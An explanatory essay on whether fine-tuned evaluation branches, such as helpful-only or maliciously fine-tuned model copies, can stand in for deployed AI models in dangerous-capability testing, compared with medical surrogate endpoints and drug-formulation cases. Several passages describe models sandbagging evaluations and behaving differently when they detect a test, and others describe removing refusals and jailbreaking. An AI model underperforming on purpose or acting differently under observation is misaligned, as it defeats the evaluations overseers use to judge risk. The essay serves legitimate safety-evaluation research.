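# Can a Fine-Tuned Evaluation Branch Stand In for a Deployed AI Model?

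## What an evaluation branch is and what it stands in for

An evaluation branch is a copy of an AI model that a developer fine-tunes for testing and never releases. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. Developers use branches mainly to measure dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They use the branch's scores to judge a different model, the one intended for the public, and that judgement can determine whether they release it and with what protections.

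Medicine relies on similar inferences. Drug trials often measure cholesterol or tumour size because waiting for heart attacks or deaths would take years. Biostatisticians call such a measure a surrogate. It stands in for the true endpoint, which is the outcome that matters but is too slow, rare or dangerous to observe. Statisticians have worked out in some detail what evidence would justify trusting a surrogate. For an evaluation branch, the corresponding question is what evidence would show that its scores predict harm from the system people use.

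### How a branch leaves the main line of training

A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. At any moment the developer can save the weights to a file, called a snapshot, and copy it. Suppose the developer makes two copies and fine-tunes one to answer virology questions without refusing. The fine-tuning changes only that copy, which is the evaluation branch. The other copy goes through the rest of training and becomes the production model, meaning the weights that the developer releases or serves to users. The developer can therefore train the branch on questions very close to the test without teaching the production model the dangerous material or the test.

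An evaluation branch that splits off early lacks whatever the production model learned afterwards, so the two differ by that later training as well as by the branch's own. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured biological risk for Claude Mythos 5.1 on several versions of the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the expert testers generally worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which was trained to comply with requests the production model would refuse. Several automated scores also came from that snapshot, while the automated tests on novel weapons used the final model. Anthropic describes the earlier snapshot as representative, which is a judgement about how much these differences in training matter.

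Some developers skip the extra training and edit the model's weights instead. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers a Swiss family of open models, tests "abliterated" copies, whose weights have been edited to suppress refusals, alongside its release candidates. These copies serve the same purpose as a branch and raise the same question about what their scores represent.

### Why developers test a branch

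The most obvious reason to use an evaluation branch is that developers train production models to decline dangerous requests. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge may therefore mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or only that it declined to answer. Anthropic reports this problem in its automated tests on known weapons and in red teaming, where experts try to get dangerous help out of a model. *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025) describes helpful-only models as a common internal tool at the leading companies.

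A model might also hold back without refusing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define sandbagging as performing below a model's capabilities on an evaluation, potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions. They add that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's finding that readings of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Those audits concern conduct rather than capability, so the figures don't estimate how often models sandbag, but they make the worry harder to dismiss.

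Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out conditions under which fine-tuning can counter sandbagging. An aversion to harm that appears across many tasks will probably also appear during helpful-only training, which will then remove it. But a model that held back on only a few strategically important tasks could come through that training unchanged. To counter this, the developer has to fine-tune on the specific dangerous task, using examples on which the model would also hold back and a reward it would lose by doing so. Anthropic looked for sandbagging more directly, by having a grader model rate 500 transcripts of helpful-only Mythos 5.1 on tests about known weapons. None scored above 1 out of 10, though Anthropic calls the audit lightweight.

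The remaining reason for making a branch is that other people may modify the model after its release. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train its refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore see a key flaw in safety tests that cover only the released version. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker might. A branch of this kind stands in for a model that somebody else may build later. If the weights stay on the company's servers, an outsider would first have to steal them or gain access to a fine-tuning service.

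These purposes call for different amounts of training. A helpful-only model may be enough to get past refusals, but it does little to counter targeted sandbagging and may fall well short of what a well-funded attacker could produce. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a survey of company practice, describes one developer that tested a helpful-only model but did not mention domain-specific fine-tuning, and others that reported no tests.

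### The production model and the deployed system

A capability is what a model can do when someone gets the best out of it, and a propensity is what it tends to do. (Redwood Research concedes that the line between them is hard to draw precisely.) Elicitation is the work of getting that best performance, through prompts, tools or training. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) combines the two quantities by multiplication:

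effective dangerous capability = propensity to respond × capability

If a model could answer 70% of dangerous questions correctly but responds to only one in ten, the product is 7%. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets round the refusals, might raise the response rate to nine in ten and the product to 63% without changing what the model knows. The toolkit's measure is only a proxy, since it estimates capability from harmless questions and will overstate the danger if models do worse on harmful ones. A helpful-only branch is meant to push the response rate, which is the formula's propensity term, towards one so that the score mostly reflects capability.

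Bengio and colleagues define a safeguard as a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Some safeguards, such as trained refusals, are part of the model's weights. Others operate outside the model, such as classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers and block some of them. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separated the two kinds in a study of 12 commercial models. Models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in their defences, and the rate of silent blocking outside the model reached 78.6%.

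The deployed system is the production model together with its safeguards, tools, access rules and users, and one set of weights can serve more than one system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Systems also change after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% to reduce false alarms. A capability score from before that change would still hold, but a risk estimate might not. A developer that releases open weights does not know what system the model will become part of, which is why OpenAI called its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*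 (2025) a model card rather than a system card.

### Two links between a score and a harm

Suppose a developer tests a branch on laboratory troubleshooting, with questions such as why a cell culture died or which step of a protocol went wrong. The branch answers 70% of the questions correctly, and the developer concludes that the released assistant poses a low risk of helping someone produce a dangerous pathogen. Another developer sees the same score and concludes that the risk is high. Both developers infer the released assistant's troubleshooting ability from the branch's score, then infer the risk from that ability.

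The first link is the inference from the branch's capability to what the production model can be made to do. If the branch scores 70%, a determined user might also get 70% from the production model, or only 50% because refusals still interfere, or 80% because the production model went through later training that the branch missed. We can't tell from the branch's score which of these is true.

The second link is from measured capability to harm caused through the deployed system. The difficulties here have little to do with fine-tuning. Answering written questions is different from keeping cells alive in a lab. Classifiers may stop the conversation. The user might have found the same advice in a textbook, in which case the model adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Researchers try to measure the model's contribution with uplift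 studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model to how well they do it with the resources they would otherwise have. The total harm also depends on how many people try to cause it.

For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test with images, on which experts averaged 0.221. Although Anthropic treats the model as possibly able to give significant help with known weapons, it judges the catastrophic risk to be low but not negligible. That judgment rests on the classifiers, access controls and other protections; the score alone would suggest a higher risk. In another test, models design DNA fragments to evade screening. Anthropic has come to doubt that good results on this test mean the designs would work biologically, and it plans to drop the test.

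Evidence for one link does not automatically support the other. A careful uplift trial on a helpful-only branch would show what people can do with that branch, which is useful for the second link, but not whether they could do as much with the production model.

### The comparison with medicine

The standard definition of a surrogate endpoint comes from the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by a joint working group of the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health. *Surrogate Endpoint*, an entry in the French medical index CISMeF, reproduces the definition: a surrogate endpoint substitutes for a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. Researchers expect it, on scientific evidence, to predict clinical benefit or harm, though it does not measure that benefit itself. The entry adds that anyone using a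 biomarker this way must specify the clinical outcome, the class of treatment, and the patients and stage of disease.

Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* explains that regulators call a surrogate validated when sufficient evidence shows that it reliably predicts clinical benefit. They also accept unvalidated surrogates that are reasonably likely to predict it, particularly for serious diseases. Under accelerated approval, the manufacturer must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. The evidence for a surrogate can be weaker than the label "validated" suggests. In a review of 15 validation studies that the regulator conducted for cancer drugs, only one study found a strong correlation between the surrogate and overall survival.

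Much of this applies to AI evaluations. For the 70% score on troubleshooting questions, the developer would need to specify which harm it stands in for, and for which kind of model, modification, users and safeguards. But the analogy is weaker in one important respect, because a blood test comes from the patient who took the drug, while the branch is a different model from the one the developer releases. The developer therefore substitutes the branch for the production model as well as the score for the harm. A closer medical parallel would be to give one group of patients an altered version of a drug, measure their cholesterol, and infer the death rate among people who take the original.

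The alteration can also change behavior the developer didn't mean to change. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* compared helpful-only models with their ordinary counterparts and found that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often on an arithmetic test when its instructions gave it a goal that a high score would threaten. Most of the other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their counterparts, or less. Removing refusals to get a more accurate score could therefore, at least in some settings, make the score less reliable by increasing sandbagging.

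### What a branch's score can support

Developers use branches to support three claims that require different evidence. Let B be the branch's score and P the best score anyone could get from the production model on the same questions.

Claiming **an upper bound on risk** requires P to be no higher than B. An overly capable branch doesn't undermine this claim, but it makes the developer more cautious. If there were good grounds for thinking that a model scoring below 80% could not give serious help, a branch at 70% would be reassuring even if the production model could manage only 50%. Redwood Research describes this testing as a substitution in which the stand-in must be at least as dangerous as the person or model it replaces. The bound may stop holding as fine-tuning methods improve, and Redwood doubts that a developer could construct a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community.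 A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can repeat the test as methods advance and respond to what it finds, but a company can't take back weights it has published.

**Predicting the level of risk** requires P to be close to B, or to differ from it by a known amount. The developer also needs to know how much harm goes with a given P. Overestimates and underestimates both matter. Anthropic did not make such a prediction when a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. It classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to separate strong models) and the targets were simulated rather than human.

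**A prediction of change between models.** A developer may care less about a new model's score than about whether the model is more dangerous than the last one. If the old branch scored 60% and the new one scores 70%, the ten-point rise carries over to the production models as long as the gap between B and P stays the same, even if that gap is large. If the production models rose only from 50% to 52%, because the newer one's refusals are harder to bypass, the branch scores overstate the change.

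Claims of change are common, and not only for branches. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, tested a pre-release snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 partly bases its verdict about novel weapons on the finding that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. If Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1, it would repeat the mistake for Opus 5.5 even if it measured the difference between the two models accurately.

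## How a branch is built and why its scores differ from the production model's

How much a branch's score can tell us about the production model depends on how the developer made the branch. The branch may just be the model as it was some weeks before release. The developer may also have removed the model's refusals, or even trained it in a dangerous subject such as virology or hacking. Each of these steps makes the model's abilities easier to measure but adds another reason the branch's scores could differ from the production model's.

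### Near-final checkpoints

A near-final checkpoint is a snapshot of the model that the developer saved shortly before training ended. It has had no special training for the test. Testers can start work on it before the final weights are ready, so the developer doesn't have to delay the release or go ahead without the results. METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released the model on 9 November. In a later report, METR calls the snapshot "Model 3 Early".

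Because so little training separates the two, a near-final checkpoint gives good evidence of how well the production model performs on any task that neither version refuses. It is also suitable for comparing successive models, provided the developer takes each snapshot at a similar stage. But it can't establish an upper bound on ability, because the last weeks of training may add ability and the checkpoint will still refuse the tasks its safety training has already taught it to refuse.

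Refusals are hard to correct for afterwards. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, compared a pre-release checkpoint with other models on two sets of biology questions. Claude Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, yet did better than the checkpoint on the ones they answered. Scoring only the answered questions overstates a model's ability if the refused ones were harder. Suppose a model refuses 90 questions out of 100 and gets eight of the other ten right. Its corrected score is 80%, but if it refused the hardest questions, it might have scored only 40% had it answered all 100.

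### Helpful-only models

A developer can avoid that guesswork by training the checkpoint a little further so that it answers everything. Wallace and colleagues did this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss and reduced its refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0%. They report that this training can preserve general ability, as measured by tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

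For a model that stays on the company's servers, the resulting score is roughly the highest a jailbreaker could get. Wallace and colleagues use a helpful-only version of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, as an "upper-bound proxy" for what people might extract from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. With open weights, the same score is not an upper bound, because an attacker who can train away the refusals can also keep training the model.

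Anthropic tested both the fully trained and helpful-only versions of Claude Opus 5 in a simulated influence campaign, in which the model tries to plan and carry out a covert operation to sway opinion. The fully trained model refused, which is what an ordinary user would get. The helpful-only version fell well short of what an autonomous operation would require, and someone who got past the refusal could expect similar performance.

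Anthropic has also used helpful-only models to support claims about how capabilities change from one model to another. On its influence-campaign test, Anthropic found a helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 5.5 more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. That ranking applies to the underlying models only if removing refusals worked about equally well on all of them.

### Branches trained for one dangerous domain

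The most heavily modified branches are trained further on the dangerous subject, often with tools such as a web browser. A developer that wants an upper bound on the risk from open weights needs a branch like this, because attackers can do the same training. The bound covers attackers whose data, methods and hardware are no better than the developer's.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They call this method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who is technically skilled, can collect specialist data and has a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

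OpenAI started from a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss and removed its refusals. It then applied its own reinforcement learning methods, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It trained one branch on biology questions and web research, and another on hacking exercises. It has not released either branch. OpenAI left out AI self-improvement, a third area it tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the danger level there and had already been trained extensively on similar tasks.

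### What the fine-tuning changed in gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues measured the biology branch on four tests. Gryphon Free Response requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The tacit knowledge test uses multiple-choice questions about things people usually learn in the lab or from colleagues. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find errors in published laboratory procedures, and in TroubleshootingBench it has to find errors in procedures that experts wrote up from their own lab work and that are not available online. The table gives the scores in per cent as the team added each ingredient, along with scores for helpful-only o3 and an expert baseline.

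| Test | Before fine-tuning | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added | Helpful-only o3 | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | about 20 |
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 80 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

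The zero on Gryphon Free Response came entirely from refusals. Once the team removed them, the model scored 62.5%, about three times the expert baseline, and this step accounts for nearly 90% of the eventual gain. Removing refusals did little on the other three tests because they consist of harmless questions the model was already willing to answer. Browsing did help on tacit knowledge, adding 8.4 points. The specialised biology training added at most five points to any score.

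Some of these differences are too small to interpret. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so the branch's overall gain of 1.7 points amounts to about two more correct answers. TroubleshootingBench has only 52 questions. The ranking of the top two models on tacit knowledge is also somewhat uncertain, because Wallace and colleagues write that fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by a point, but o3 is ahead in their plotted scores and in OpenAI's model card.

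OpenAI's case for release relied heavily on comparing fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", its label for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If fine-tuned gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, it should be below High too. But the judgement about o3 was fairly close. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, points out that o3 had exceeded the expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. So the case for release depended a good deal on ProtocolQA, where the fine-tuned model reached only about half the expert baseline.

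Wallace and colleagues also considered marginal risk, the net new harm that the release would cause. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was in general the strongest of the open-weight models they compared, but they had not fine-tuned its rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. When they compared the models without this fine-tuning, at least one rival scored at or near gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. In the version of the paper published at a machine-learning conference in 2026, they conclude that they believe the marginal risk is limited. They also see a danger in relying on this argument alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly stronger than the last, could take open models past a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

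Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. The team used capture-the-flag challenges, exercises that involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges the gain was within the margin of error, and OpenAI puts the cybersecurity branch three points behind o3. Every model scored zero without hints in simulated networks, where it had to carry out an attack from start to finish.

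Wallace and colleagues offer several reasons. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The branch did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures were in general skills, such as managing time and sticking with a promising approach, and gpt-oss had already had extensive training in those skills.

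The gap between the branch and the original model was 71.5 points on one biology test, less than three on two others, and hard to distinguish from zero in hacking. A developer can't assume that the gap on one test holds for the rest.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine the method before the release. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. By OpenAI's count it adopted nine of the 17, though METR's own table adds up to eight. (The model card gives 11 of 22, because it combines the recommendations of all the reviewers.)

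Some of the changes directly affected the scores. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added training exercises closer to ProtocolQA and published results for a version of the model with only the refusals removed. Without those results, readers couldn't tell how much of the branch's improvement came from new skill rather than new willingness to answer.

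METR's remaining concern was the threshold for calling a model High. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines the model would need to exceed. OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process" that also considers threat models and safeguards. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

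This gap matters for the claim that the branch sets an upper bound. A score of 28.2% is reassuring if the developer decided beforehand that serious danger begins at, say, 50%. If outsiders can't see the threshold, they can't check whether the developer changed it after seeing the results. METR would ideally like developers to publish their thresholds and not revise them for each new model.

METR's review had a narrow scope. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft, though it says its conclusions did not change.

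OpenAI also did not examine actors with more resources than its imagined attacker. For example, METR suggests that a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for its own work and then publish the new weights. An attacker could download those weights without having the money or skill to produce them, and the gpt-oss branch would not set an upper limit on what that attacker could do.

### Why a branch can score too high

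Training on material that resembles a test can raise the score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. This could happen with the ProtocolQA exercises, which the team created by having o3 insert mistakes into laboratory procedures. A model that practises on them may get better at finding planted mistakes without getting better at rescuing a failed experiment. A developer estimating an upper bound may accept that possibility in order to make a thorough attempt, but an inflated score would introduce error into a prediction of the level of risk.

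In this case the error was probably small, because the biology training added only 2.6 points on ProtocolQA and 1.1 on TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures the model could not have seen online. The team took precautions in cybersecurity too, keeping the professional challenges out of training, omitting the branch's scores on challenges used in training, and blocking websites with published solutions.

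A branch may also reflect more skill than real attackers have. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's best internal methods, and they say that assembling some of their biology data probably takes more expertise than a novice has, whereas the High threshold is about novices. P is the best score that anyone could get from the production model, so a capable attacker's results count toward it. But B overstates the result when a developer uses it to predict what a typical attacker will achieve.

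The discrepancy can be larger for closed models. Users who can't train the weights are limited to prompts and the tools the company allows, so a branch that experts spent months preparing could score far higher than those users could get the model to score.

### Why a branch can score too low

The developer may not have tried hard enough, or in the right way. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and patchy. It covered cryptography puzzles well, for instance, but included no real software flaws that were unknown to the vendor. Their scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work, were basic. More elaborate scaffolds, which divide a task among several copies of the model, have done better in other research.

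They also did not restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of gpt-oss's original training data, which a determined attacker might try to do. OpenAI's o4-mini was trained on roughly twice as much biology data as gpt-oss and is about as capable in general, but it did no better on the biology tests. They infer that adding the data back may not bring an attacker quick gains.

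Fine-tuning can also damage the model. When OpenAI removed refusals, the ProtocolQA score fell from 26.5% to 22.5%, a difference of about four questions that may be due to chance. But if OpenAI had stopped there and reported only the helpful-only model's score, it would have published a lower score than the unmodified model had reached. A developer that wants an upper bound should at least test every version it has and report the highest score on each test.

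The branch may also deliberately underperform on evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Researchers have tested how well training recovers abilities that a model conceals, and their results help indicate how much this should worry anyone who relies on a branch.

Attackers can also simply try more often. On the hacking challenges, OpenAI counted a success if the model solved a challenge at least once in 12 attempts. To estimate what more attempts would achieve, Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula:

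share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α reflects how much the attempts differ from one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes, α is lower. At an α of 0.5, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts is only about 31%.

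The team estimated from gpt-oss's scores that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching public code for vulnerabilities, but probably not for someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed.

Finally, people keep improving tools after the developer has finished testing. OpenAI says in its model card that the biology tests used "maximum elicitation conditions" to find the model's upper-bound capabilities, but that the hacking results are likely lower bounds because better scaffolding could raise them substantially. The same caution would apply to the biology scores.

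A branch's score can contain errors in both directions. For example, practice on test-like questions might raise the score by eight points while weak scaffolding lowers it by ten. If the production model, with better tools and no such practice, scored 72%, the branch would score 70%. The scores would be close only because the errors nearly cancel. On a test with less familiar questions, the practice would no longer offset the weak scaffolding, and the branch would fall further below the production model.

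### Which versions developers test

Anthropic's system cards from the summer and autumn of 2026 report results for several versions of each model. In June, Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, with the safeguards for high-risk subjects such as biology and cybersecurity lifted in Mythos 5. On 1 September, it reported risk evaluations of Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with more permissive safeguards. The influence-campaign test and some of the biological tests used a helpful-only snapshot instead.

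Later that month, Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. Anthropic's customers use the model with those safeguards, so the finding applies to the model alone and not to the product.

In all of these cases, Anthropic made the test version by leaving out refusals or safeguards, not by training the model to be better at designing weapons or running propaganda. The scores are therefore weak evidence for an upper bound on what someone with the weights and a training budget could build.

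Some of Anthropic's risk assessments also rely on comparisons with earlier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the alignment risk update for Mythos 5.2 as a "delta", a change from the previous assessment. If Anthropic changes which kind of version it tests from one model to the next, such comparisons become harder to interpret.

OpenAI has made helpful-only versions of several models, including ChatGPT agent, and for gpt-oss it added specialised training. A former OpenAI employee writes in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, and that no other company, including Google and Anthropic, had done so. The essay adds that OpenAI's public reports did not make clear whether it was keeping that commitment.

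These differences make it risky to compare companies by their published scores. If one company reports 60% for a helpful-only model and another reports 65% for a model it spent weeks training in virology, the first company's model may well be more dangerous.

### How far to push a branch

The essay's main argument is that a company that never makes specialised versions will underestimate what its models could do for people who want to misuse them. A commenter who helped start work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022 recalled warning colleagues then that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning didn't eventually become an important part of them. The commenter wrote that everyone had agreed, but that almost three years later fine-tuning was still not the norm.

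Another commenter objected that no test before release can include the most capable version of a model, because that version won't exist until people fine-tune the released model for new purposes and build better scaffolds. Someone replied that this was mostly right, but that companies sometimes already use specialised versions internally and don't seem to test those either.

The objection is right about upper bounds, but it doesn't justify testing only the ordinary version. A company can test the strongest versions it already has with little extra effort. Beyond that minimum, it has to decide where to stop, and the available rules for deciding all have weaknesses.

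OpenAI set its limit by describing an attacker and spending roughly what that attacker could spend. The rule is clear, and outsiders can argue about whether the budget is realistic. But the same money buys more each year as methods improve and computing gets cheaper, so a limit that was reasonable in August 2025 will gradually cover fewer attackers.

Another rule is to stop when further effort no longer raises the score. Wallace and colleagues looked for such plateaus. Taking the most popular answer from several attempts brought no improvement on the one biology test for which they report it, and none of the additional techniques they tried in cybersecurity added more than four points. But a plateau shows only that one technique has stopped helping, and another may still work. On the tacit knowledge test, removing refusals lowered gpt-oss's score by a point. A developer that had tried nothing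 else might have concluded that the model's limit was 68%, but giving it a web browser raised its score to 75.4%.

A developer can also leave a margin for improvements it expects others to discover. If serious danger begins at a score of 80% and later tools might add ten points, the developer should treat 70% as its limit. This margin is hard to estimate, especially for open weights, because it has to cover every improvement anyone makes while the weights remain in circulation.

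Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace. Those models would then not receive the kind of low score that helped justify releasing gpt-oss. They suggest that developers will need other ways to release such models safely, including preventing users from training them for certain tasks.

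## Cases where the version tested was not the version sold

Manufacturers often change a product after testing it and keep relying on the old results. That can be reasonable, since repeating every test after every change would be slow and expensive. In the four cases below, someone used evidence about one version of a product to support a claim about another, as a developer does when it infers a production model's abilities from an evaluation branch. Misleading surrogate endpoints and Volkswagen's emissions software are a different kind of failure, because people bought the same drug or car that was tested.

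### Epoetin alfa and a rare anaemia

Epoetin alfa is a manufactured version of erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells. Doctors use it to treat anaemia, especially in people with kidney failure. Johnson & Johnson sold it outside the United States as Eprex and originally stabilised it with albumin, a protein from human blood. In 1998, as a safety measure, the European Union told the company to stop using albumin, and the company switched to a synthetic additive, polysorbate 80. The active ingredient stayed the same, and doctors kept prescribing Eprex based on their experience with the albumin version.

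Dialysis centres in France, and later elsewhere, then began to see more cases of pure red cell aplasia, a severe anaemia in which the bone marrow almost stops making red blood cells. The patients' immune systems had produced antibodies that neutralised erythropoietin. The UK regulator warned doctors about 40 cases among Eprex patients, a rate of less than 1 in 10,000, according to BioCentury's *U.K. releases Eprex letter*. These patients had taken the drug for months or years before their anaemia worsened. Other brands of erythropoietin didn't help them, and they came to depend on transfusions.

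Cases of this kind normally occur at a rate of 0.02 to 0.03 per 10,000 patient-years, where a patient-year is one person treated for one year. The rate peaked at 4.5 in 2002 and 2003, mainly because of one epoetin alfa preparation. Suppose Johnson & Johnson had run a bridging study, a comparison meant to show that results from one version of a product carry over to another, and had given the new formulation to 300 people for a year. If cases occur independently at a rate of r per patient-year, the chance of seeing at least one in n patient-years is

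1 − e^(−rn)

At the peak rate, r is 0.00045 and the chance is about 13%. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, the company would have needed about 6,700 people on the new formulation for a year. A small study could still have shown, perhaps correctly, that the two formulations raised red blood cell counts equally well.

The cause is less certain than the timing. *The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation*, published in 2005, describes a technical investigation which found that organic compounds had leached from the syringes' uncoated rubber stoppers into the polysorbate formulation. The investigators considered this the most probable cause. GaBI Online's *Epoetin alfa and pure red cell aplasia* explains that such compounds can act as adjuvants, which strengthen an immune response, and concludes that the new formulation was responsible, "although not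 directly". Other researchers suspected that the polysorbate itself provoked the immune system by making epoetin molecules cluster.

Later events don't settle the dispute. Cases fell after Johnson & Johnson coated the stoppers, but its subsidiary Janssen-Cilag had also told doctors to give Eprex to kidney patients only intravenously. Most cases had followed injections under the skin, so either measure could explain the fall. In *Increase in antibody-mediated Pure Red Cell Aplasia (PRCA) cases with subcutaneous administration* (2013), Singapore's Health Sciences Authority reported an unexpected rise in cases there during 2012 and 2013, again after injections under the skin. This rise came years after Johnson & Johnson had coated the stoppers in all its prefilled syringes, which suggests that the stoppers were not the only possible trigger.

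If the stoppers did cause most of the earlier cases, chemists might have caught the problem by storing the new formulation in its real syringes and testing it for rubber compounds, but only if they had already suspected the stoppers. Otherwise, the only way to compare the versions in enough patients was to monitor patients after the change and record which version each had received. Similarly, a few hundred test questions can show that an evaluation branch is about as capable as the production model on average, but they are unlikely to reveal a behaviour that appears in one conversation out of several thousand.

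### Alglucosidase alfa from a larger bioreactor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was much less willing to let evidence from one version of alglucosidase alfa support another. The drug is an enzyme that treats Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder that destroys muscle and can be fatal. The FDA approved it in April 2006 as Genzyme's Myozyme. Genzyme could not meet demand with 160-litre batches, so it asked to sell the same drug from a 2,000-litre process. Chemistry World's *Genzyme's Myozyme knocked back after scale-up* reports that the FDA refused because of small structural differences between the two products.

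The differences were in the carbohydrates attached to the protein, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA calls one Myozyme different from another*. The FDA treated the drug from the larger tank as a different product, so Genzyme had to file a new application. The analytical comparison had already shown the differences, but nobody knew how much they mattered to patients.

Genzyme did have a clinical trial of the 2,000-litre product, which Kammerman (2008) reviewed for the FDA in *Statistical Comments*. In the trial, 60 people with the late-onset form of the disease received the drug and 30 received a placebo. By their last visit, the treated patients could walk about 25 metres further in six minutes than at the start, while the placebo group had lost about 3 metres. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups ran from 2 to 54 metres.

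Kammerman had reservations about how firm this result was. Genzyme had changed the main measure during the trial and the statistical model after seeing the data. A simple comparison of first and last visits gave a p-value of 0.035, below the usual cutoff of 0.05. But the trial had assigned patients with an algorithm that kept the groups balanced. When the analysts reran that algorithm 10,000 times to see what differences chance could produce, the p-value rose to 0.06. The drug's effect on breathing was statistically significant under both methods.

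The trial compared the 2,000-litre drug with a placebo, so even a much clearer result would have shown only that the drug worked, not that it worked as well as the 160-litre drug. The trial also included no infants, who have the most severe form of the disease. In 2010 the FDA approved the product under a separate name, Lumizyme. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* restricted it to patients aged eight and over with late-onset disease and no sign of an enlarged heart.

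The FDA's caution complicated supply. According to *Myozyme 2000 L supply update* (2009), from the patient association AMDA, American patients under 18 were still receiving the drug made at the 160-litre scale in January 2009. Others received the 2,000-litre version through a temporary access programme, and patients elsewhere in the world were already using it.

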